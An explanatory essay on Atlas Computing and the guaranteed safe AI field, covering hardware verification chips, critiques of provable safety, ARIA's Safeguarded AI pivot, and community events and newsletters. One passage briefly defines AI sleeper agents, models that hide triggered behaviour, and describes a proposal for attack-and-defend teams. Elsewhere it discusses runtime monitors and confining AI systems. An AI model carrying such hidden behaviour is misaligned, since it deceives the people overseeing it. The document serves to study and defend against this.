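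According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024), the flexHEG funders wanted mechanisms that would make a successful attack by a hostile state too expensive to be attractive, not impossible. Training a frontier model took tens of thousands of chips at the time, so requiring costly and unreliable physical work on each chip would probably deter attackers. This is a sensible engineering standard, but whether a chip meets it depends on attackers' budgets, so nobody can prove it from the chip's design.

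Later designs have kept to this approach. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann, 2025) again proposed a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor to verify claims about how people use the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed spreading thousands of independent security blocks through each chip. Each block would check a cryptographic licence that includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old licence. An attacker would face thousands of these blocks, but none of them is proven to be unbreakable.

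### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's reply

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of the hope for guarantees about the physical world, aimed at the GS AI framework and the earlier paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. He argued that a proof is only about symbols, and that it applies to the world only as well as the model describes the world. For example, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself, or even what the software would do if a transistor failed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk.

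Dickson also thought the most serious threats were too complex to model. He argued that to predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, researchers would have to simulate it in a complete human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers also lack the data to start such a simulation. A multi-year project at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson doubted that human-level AI would close these gaps soon, since human experts had already spent millions of hours on them.

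Dickson's last objection was that even if a proof about a DNA synthesis machine is correct, the owner has to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. He concluded that such guarantees would always need intensive, continuous physical inspection.

Omohundro replied that he mostly wanted to prove more mundane things. He agreed that nobody can yet tell whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmful. But a synthesis machine could refuse any sequence without a digital signature from a regulator, and erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers would then have to prove only that the machine checks signatures and detects tampering. The proof wouldn't need to cover biology, though the regulator would still have to decide which sequences to sign.

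He also pointed out that people can prove things about a physical system without simulating it. For an ideal mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where v is the speed and x the distance from the resting point. The mass can therefore never move further than √(2E/k) from that point, however long it oscillates. Few systems are so simple, and Omohundro conceded that the detailed behaviour of intelligent ones would be hard to predict. He proposed to put constraints on them and prove that they stay within those.

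Omohundro's bridge example was less persuasive. He argued that engineers build bridges that last for centuries by following design rules, and that a proof checker could confirm that a bridge designed by an AI system follows them too. A commenter objected that the rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a hostile designer could obey every rule and still build one that collapses. Omohundro accepted that today's engineering practices would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that more detailed models were needed. A list of toxicity tests has the same weakness if the AI system proposing molecules is trying to get a harmful one approved.

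### Working with an imperfect model

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. Part of their answer is to state the model's uncertainty and carry it through the proof, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee, but for toxicity the guarantee might be too weak to use.

A model can also be made conservative, so that it overestimates the possible effects of an action. Nobody can model people precisely, so "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" suggests listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, and requiring the proof to hold for every one. A conservative toxicity model would similarly reject any molecule unlike those already tested, but this would also rule out many useful drugs.

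If shutting down an AI system would be dangerous, as in a moving car, the runtime monitor can hand control to a trustworthy backup. Developers can also verify the AI system for a short period and require a new verification before it continues. In the formula, cutting n from 1,000 to 10 raises the guarantee from 37% to 99% when ε = 0.001. But over a hundred such periods in a row, the guarantee falls back to 37% unless people detect errors or improve the model in between. Monitoring works better for a power grid, where faults show up quickly, than for a drug whose side effects take years to appear.

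The paper also makes two more general arguments. The first is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, though explicit assumptions can still be false. The second is that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This inference seems hasty, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier has to cover every plan the attacker might choose.

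Dickson's objections about complexity apply only partly to the toxicity project, because laboratories can measure each parameter directly without simulating a human body. The objections still apply to inferring from the test results that a substance is safe for people. Atlas's specification language could have supported claims about the tests, and perhaps helped researchers choose molecules for further study, but it could not have guaranteed that a substance would cause no harm.

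These objections mostly don't apply to the chips. A limit on the size of a training run concerns the chip's own operations, so the proof needs no model of human bodies or minds. The project also didn't have to wait for human-level AI, since the funders wanted prototypes within 12 months. But the limits of physical modelling still matter for tamper detection, because an attacker may use a method the designers never considered.

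The problem of identity applies fully to chips. A perfect design offers little protection if a factory secretly alters it, and *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that no single technique protects adequately against such attacks. However, the inspections may be less demanding than Dickson feared. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that people could add to existing AI hardware, in principle with off-the-shelf parts. It would still need guards, access controls and inspectors to check that the devices are wired and installed correctly, but the inspectors would not have to examine the inside of the chips.

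## Atlas in the guaranteed safe AI community

Atlas's projects in software, toxicology and chip security needed more specialists than it could employ, so it also tried to bring them together. In *Announcing Atlas Computing*, Miyazono described Atlas's work as building prototypes and "creating an ecosystem" around Dalrymple's ARIA programme.

### The goals for 2024

In February 2024, Miyazono set Atlas three main goals for the year, besides starting the toxicity competition. Atlas planned to hold a 200-person conference on AI architectures with provable safety properties, and to convince NIST, the US standards agency, that its approaches to AI should include such architectures. It also hoped to persuade at least one government official to train more researchers in AI and formal verification. Miyazono had found individual supporters of combining the two fields at AWS, at the research institute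 SRI and in four US government bodies, including DARPA and the National Security Agency. He reported that the main obstacle seemed to be a shortage of talent.

Atlas does not appear to have met any of these goals in 2024. It held its first sizeable events in 2025, and the largest published attendance for one of them is 42. When Miyazono set the NIST goal, he was still asking readers for introductions there, and in his updates from April 2025 to February 2026 he mentioned neither the agency nor an official who had agreed to expand training. Others have since taken up the training problem. In 2026, Dougherty was recruiting mentors for a new fellowship in secure program synthesis, the automatic generation of software along with evidence that it is secure.

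According to *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024), the research organisation FAR.AI, not Atlas, held the workshop that produced "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI". It took place in Berkeley on 19 April 2024, a week after Atlas's announcement, and the participants had arrived at similar ideas independently. Atlas's own early workshops were small and dealt with provable safety properties and with "boundaries", an attempt to define safety as keeping the separation between an agent and its surroundings intact. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, gave $40,000 towards the boundaries workshop, which Miyazono co-organised.

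### The mailing list, the seminars and the newsletter

The most durable thing Atlas started was a public mailing list, set up by February 2024. Anyone could read the messages, and Atlas approved new posters mainly to keep out spam. What appears to be the same list, *guaranteed-safe-ai*, had 219 threads by September 2025. Miyazono had started only three of the 30 most recent, compared with nine by Orpheus Lummis and eight by Quinn Dougherty.

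The list sometimes led to practical help. In January 2025, the researcher Agustín Martínez Suñé posted about SafePlanBench, a project still in progress, and Miyazono replied that he had just given it its first $500. Martínez Suñé is now science and technology lead of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

Lummis runs the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, a monthly series of online talks. Bengio spoke in November 2024 about bounds on the risk from an AI system's actions. In July 2025 Tan Zhi Xuan, another author of the 2024 paper, spoke about building cooperative AI through inverse planning, or inferring people's goals from what they do. The event page for the seminar *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification* lists 52 attendees, a respectable audience for such a specialised subject.

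The seminar series still had its original name when *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk by Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois. The talk was about certifying properties of frontier models themselves, such as how likely a conversation is to produce a catastrophic answer. Dougherty considers proofs about neural networks a dead end, so the community has not settled what it should verify.

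Dougherty writes the newsletter, originally called *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Dougherty asked readers about a new name, and the next edition, for November and December, was called *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Dougherty still liked the 2024 paper but called it "very scifi", and saw more to gain from relatively easy, uncontroversial work that nobody would do by default. Dougherty also objected that the word "guarantee" didn't suggest Swiss cheese, the usual image for several layers of defence that each have holes. Dougherty wanted to write more directly about AI security, mainly the confinement of AI systems.

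The newsletter kept that name for only a few months, and by the April and May 2026 edition it was called *AI Security via Formal Methods*. Dougherty also invited readers to start a competing newsletter or take over this one.

The objection to "guarantee" is partly about tone, since the 2024 paper presents GS AI as one safety method among several. But Dougherty also worries about holes that no world model covers. The more modest name is probably better for someone trying to interest security engineers, who expect every defence to have holes.

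### The 2025 summit and the FMxAI meetings

The event closest to the conference Atlas had planned took place in San Francisco on 8 and 9 March 2025. *Guaranteed Safe AI Summit* (2025) lists the organisers as Miyazono, Nora Ammann (then a technical specialist at ARIA) and Ben Goldhaber (of the Future of Life Foundation). The Beneficial AI Foundation, Atlas's partner on the Specification IDE, sponsored the event, and the research laboratory FutureHouse provided the venue. About 40 people from research, industry and philanthropy attended.

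Seven of the nine listed speakers had co-written the 2024 paper: Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple, Clark Barrett and Sanjit Seshia. The other two were the computer scientists Luke Ong and Dawn Song. Ammann and Goldhaber were also co-authors. The summit was meant to identify what was holding the field back and to start collaborations. This group suited that purpose, but its makeup is not much evidence that Atlas was winning over people outside the existing circle. Miyazono reported "a few small wins" and hoped that a large collaboration would follow, but described neither. The organisers considered a second summit that autumn, but there is no public sign that they held one.

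Atlas's other events focused on formal methods. Atlas Computing's *Symposium on Formal Methods for RUST at ICSE 2025* (2025) describes a meeting in Ottawa, held alongside a large software engineering conference, and lists 42 attendees and AWS as the main sponsor. Atlas organised it in response to TRACTOR, a DARPA programme on translating C into Rust, which is also the task in the framework's Example 4.1. Rust prevents many memory errors by design, but programs can contain "unsafe" sections that bypass its checks, and Rust's standard library has many such sections. The speakers presented tools for verifying Rust code, including AWS's Kani and Microsoft's Aeneas.

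In April 2025 Miyazono wrote that Atlas had postponed another event on formal methods and AI, planned for the same conference, to organise something bigger. The bigger event was probably FMxAI, which he scheduled for 3 to 5 October in the San Francisco Bay Area. Atlas was not the only organiser of such events. *Proof Scaling Meeting* (2024) advertised a two-day meeting in Berkeley in December 2024 for 20 to 40 people, on using AI to scale up formal verification and on verifying AI systems. Dougherty had used the mailing list to offer places at the meeting.

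In November 2025, Miyazono reported that 70% of respondents to a survey of FMxAI attendees would attend another such event and highly recommend it to colleagues. He didn't say in that update how many people had attended or responded. Atlas also planned a meeting for June 2026. The only public record of it is an entry in Atlas's ledger for reimbursing expenses from the "FMxAI 2026 June event", which doesn't show who came or what they discussed.

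### ARIA's change of course

While Atlas was organising these meetings, the programme it had set out to support changed direction. Dalrymple's original plan had three parts: modelling and proof tools, machine-learning research to train AI systems to use them, and applications to physical systems. Dalrymple hoped that if the applications worked, governments and companies would agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

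ARIA dropped the machine-learning part first. It had earmarked £18 million for this part, nearly a third of the programme's £59 million, and planned to fund a single team. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the abilities he had wanted the team to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

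Dougherty, who had already reported the cancellation, thought the reasoning was roughly right but was surprised that Dalrymple hadn't allowed for such progress in the original plan. Dougherty speculated that the difficulty of giving a new organisation both so much money and the right incentives may also have played a part.

Dalrymple used the change to extend the toolkit from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. He proposed a first demonstration: a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send messages that once travelled on dedicated wires. He also expected AI companies to train models on the tools, because a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests.

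ARIA then dropped its planned second round of physical applications. The team explains on ARIA's programme page that it had hoped developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but that this hypothesis had proved false. A gatekeeper protects people only if nobody can reach the powerful AI behind it by another route. The existing application projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

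Ammann took over as programme director in early 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In the programme's new thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would instead make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity, and the £18 million would go to the tools. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

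The new thesis is narrower in its immediate applications but still ambitious in its mathematics. Ammann wants a common language for models that mix software, physical dynamics, chance and neural networks, and a database that accepts a theorem only if a checked proof comes with it. Another aim is to make more use of certificates, compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a number V, calculated from the state of a power grid, starts no higher than some limit c and can never increase:

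V(next state) ≤ V(current state).

If V is above c in every dangerous state, the grid can never reach one. Omohundro's spring example works the same way, with energy as V. For complicated systems, researchers can train a neural network to find a suitable V and check it with a small, trusted program.

This brought ARIA close to Atlas's choice in early 2024 to start with software and specification tools. The thesis also includes something very like the Specification IDE. Ammann argues that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need tools that reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

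There is no evidence that Atlas caused the shift, although the people involved knew one another well. Atlas had wanted tools it could build with existing techniques and a small budget, while ARIA was responding to faster AI progress and the growing threat of cyberattacks. Both organisations took encouragement from DARPA's HACMS programme, and Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. ARIA has kept the world model, which Atlas never developed. In its thesis, ARIA envisages moving on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though its programme is due to end in late 2027.

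### From building tools to finding owners

Atlas Computing changed course in August 2025, before ARIA announced its own pivot. It said it would help specialists work on important, neglected problems related to powerful AI. It planned to publish a list of problems, with possible solutions and the skills each would need, and then help a small group with those skills get started. The solution might be a company, a nonprofit, a policy or a project inside an AI laboratory.

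Miyazono had meanwhile become a research fellow at Convergent Research. He thought formal verification and hardware governance made more sense at the scale of an FRO, and said he would do much of this work in his new role. Because this had been much of his work at Atlas, the organization needed a new focus. Tzu Kit Chan, who joined as chief of staff, helped shape the new strategy.

*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, a policy proposal Miyazono published that month for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, illustrates the problems he had in mind. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger activates hidden behaviour. The proposal called for the Department of Defense to lead an effort in which some teams attack AI models and others defend them, an approach that requires no world model or proof.

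By November 2025 Atlas had a public list of opportunities for new organisations. The list covered biosecurity and the protection of model weights, among other risks, and had about 20 challenges in cybersecurity alone. Miyazono hoped to hire a small group of "field strategists" to start in December or January. In February 2026 he was still recruiting them, now to start later in the quarter, and was showing funders a draft proposal and budget. He argued that grantmakers often complain that too few organisations can solve the most important problems. Atlas would therefore start from a problem, design the solution most likely to work and only then look for someone to lead it.

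The new strategy may suit Atlas better than building tools. Several of its projects depended on finding the right person, and the two that went furthest left with their leaders. Mehmet Sencan's chip project became Earendil. Jason Gross left to start Theorem Labs, according to *Sourcing owners for neglected AI risks*, an unofficial copy of Atlas Computing's homepage from about April 2026. Dougherty, who had seen demonstrations that Theorem had not made public, praised the company in autumn 2025 for combining proofs with tests on many generated inputs. The toxicity competition apparently never found a leader. But the new strategy makes Atlas's contribution harder to measure, since a successful organisation might have started without Atlas's help.

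The homepage uses cybersecurity as its example of a neglected problem. People often propose pairing an AI system that finds vulnerabilities with another that fixes them, but attackers could use the first system too. With formal verification, developers could prove that new software is free of whole classes of bugs without knowing what the old bugs were. Others in the community did not want to wait for that. In the January to March 2026 edition of *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?*, Dougherty urged readers to run such a pair of AI agents on important open-source software. It also reported that the company AISLE had found 12 previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, apparently without formal methods.

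### CSLib and the planned research organisation

Atlas continued some work on formal methods. Alexandre Rademaker, who joined in 2025 to work on the Specification IDE, is also technical lead of CSLib, a project to express the concepts of an undergraduate computer science degree in Lean. Barrett and Swarat Chaudhuri are among its leaders. The project is meant to give people writing specifications shared definitions of, say, a graph or an algorithm's running time. This saves work, and more people are likely to notice a mistake in a definition they share.

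In February 2026 Miyazono reported that Rademaker had launched CSLib's website and a project to formalise AWS's bignum library. Bignum libraries do arithmetic on integers too large for a processor to handle in one step, which many kinds of cryptography require. Dougherty liked CSLib but doubted that ordinary software draws much on an undergraduate curriculum, since most programmers spend their time connecting existing services. That doubt seems justified for a typical business application, but it mostly doesn't apply to the bignum project, because the library's functions have exact mathematical definitions and a great deal of software relies on cryptography.

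The larger plan is an FRO that would build tools to generate and validate formal specifications. According to the copied homepage, Miyazono is still designing it with Convergent Research. In late 2025 Dougherty wrote that someone should fund an organisation to find out what people want from software and check that specifications express it, and asked whether anyone was working on this. Atlas had received money from Schmidt Sciences for much the same purpose earlier that year, so the question suggests that even people close to Atlas had paid little attention to the Specification IDE.

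Money is the obvious difficulty. For its first FROs, Convergent Research looked for projects needing 10 to 30 full-time staff, $20 million to $50 million and three to seven years, according to *Focused Research Organizations* (Marblestone, 2025). By April 2026 Atlas had raised about $2.07 million in total and had about $167,000 left. Amazon had given it $75,000 since February, for a purpose the ledger does not record. No funder has publicly committed to the specification FRO, and no one has announced that Atlas found the money for its field strategists.

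The timescale may be a problem too. In a memo, Dougherty questioned whether anyone could choose a focus that would still make sense after five years of rapid change in AI, and proposed "microFROs" that would work for 90 to 200 days and then close. ARIA's cancelled machine-learning team is an example of the risk, since general-purpose models overtook its plan before the team existed. Specification tools may be less exposed, because users still have to decide what they want even as models improve, but a tool designed around the models of 2026 could need rebuilding long before a seven-year organisation finished its work.
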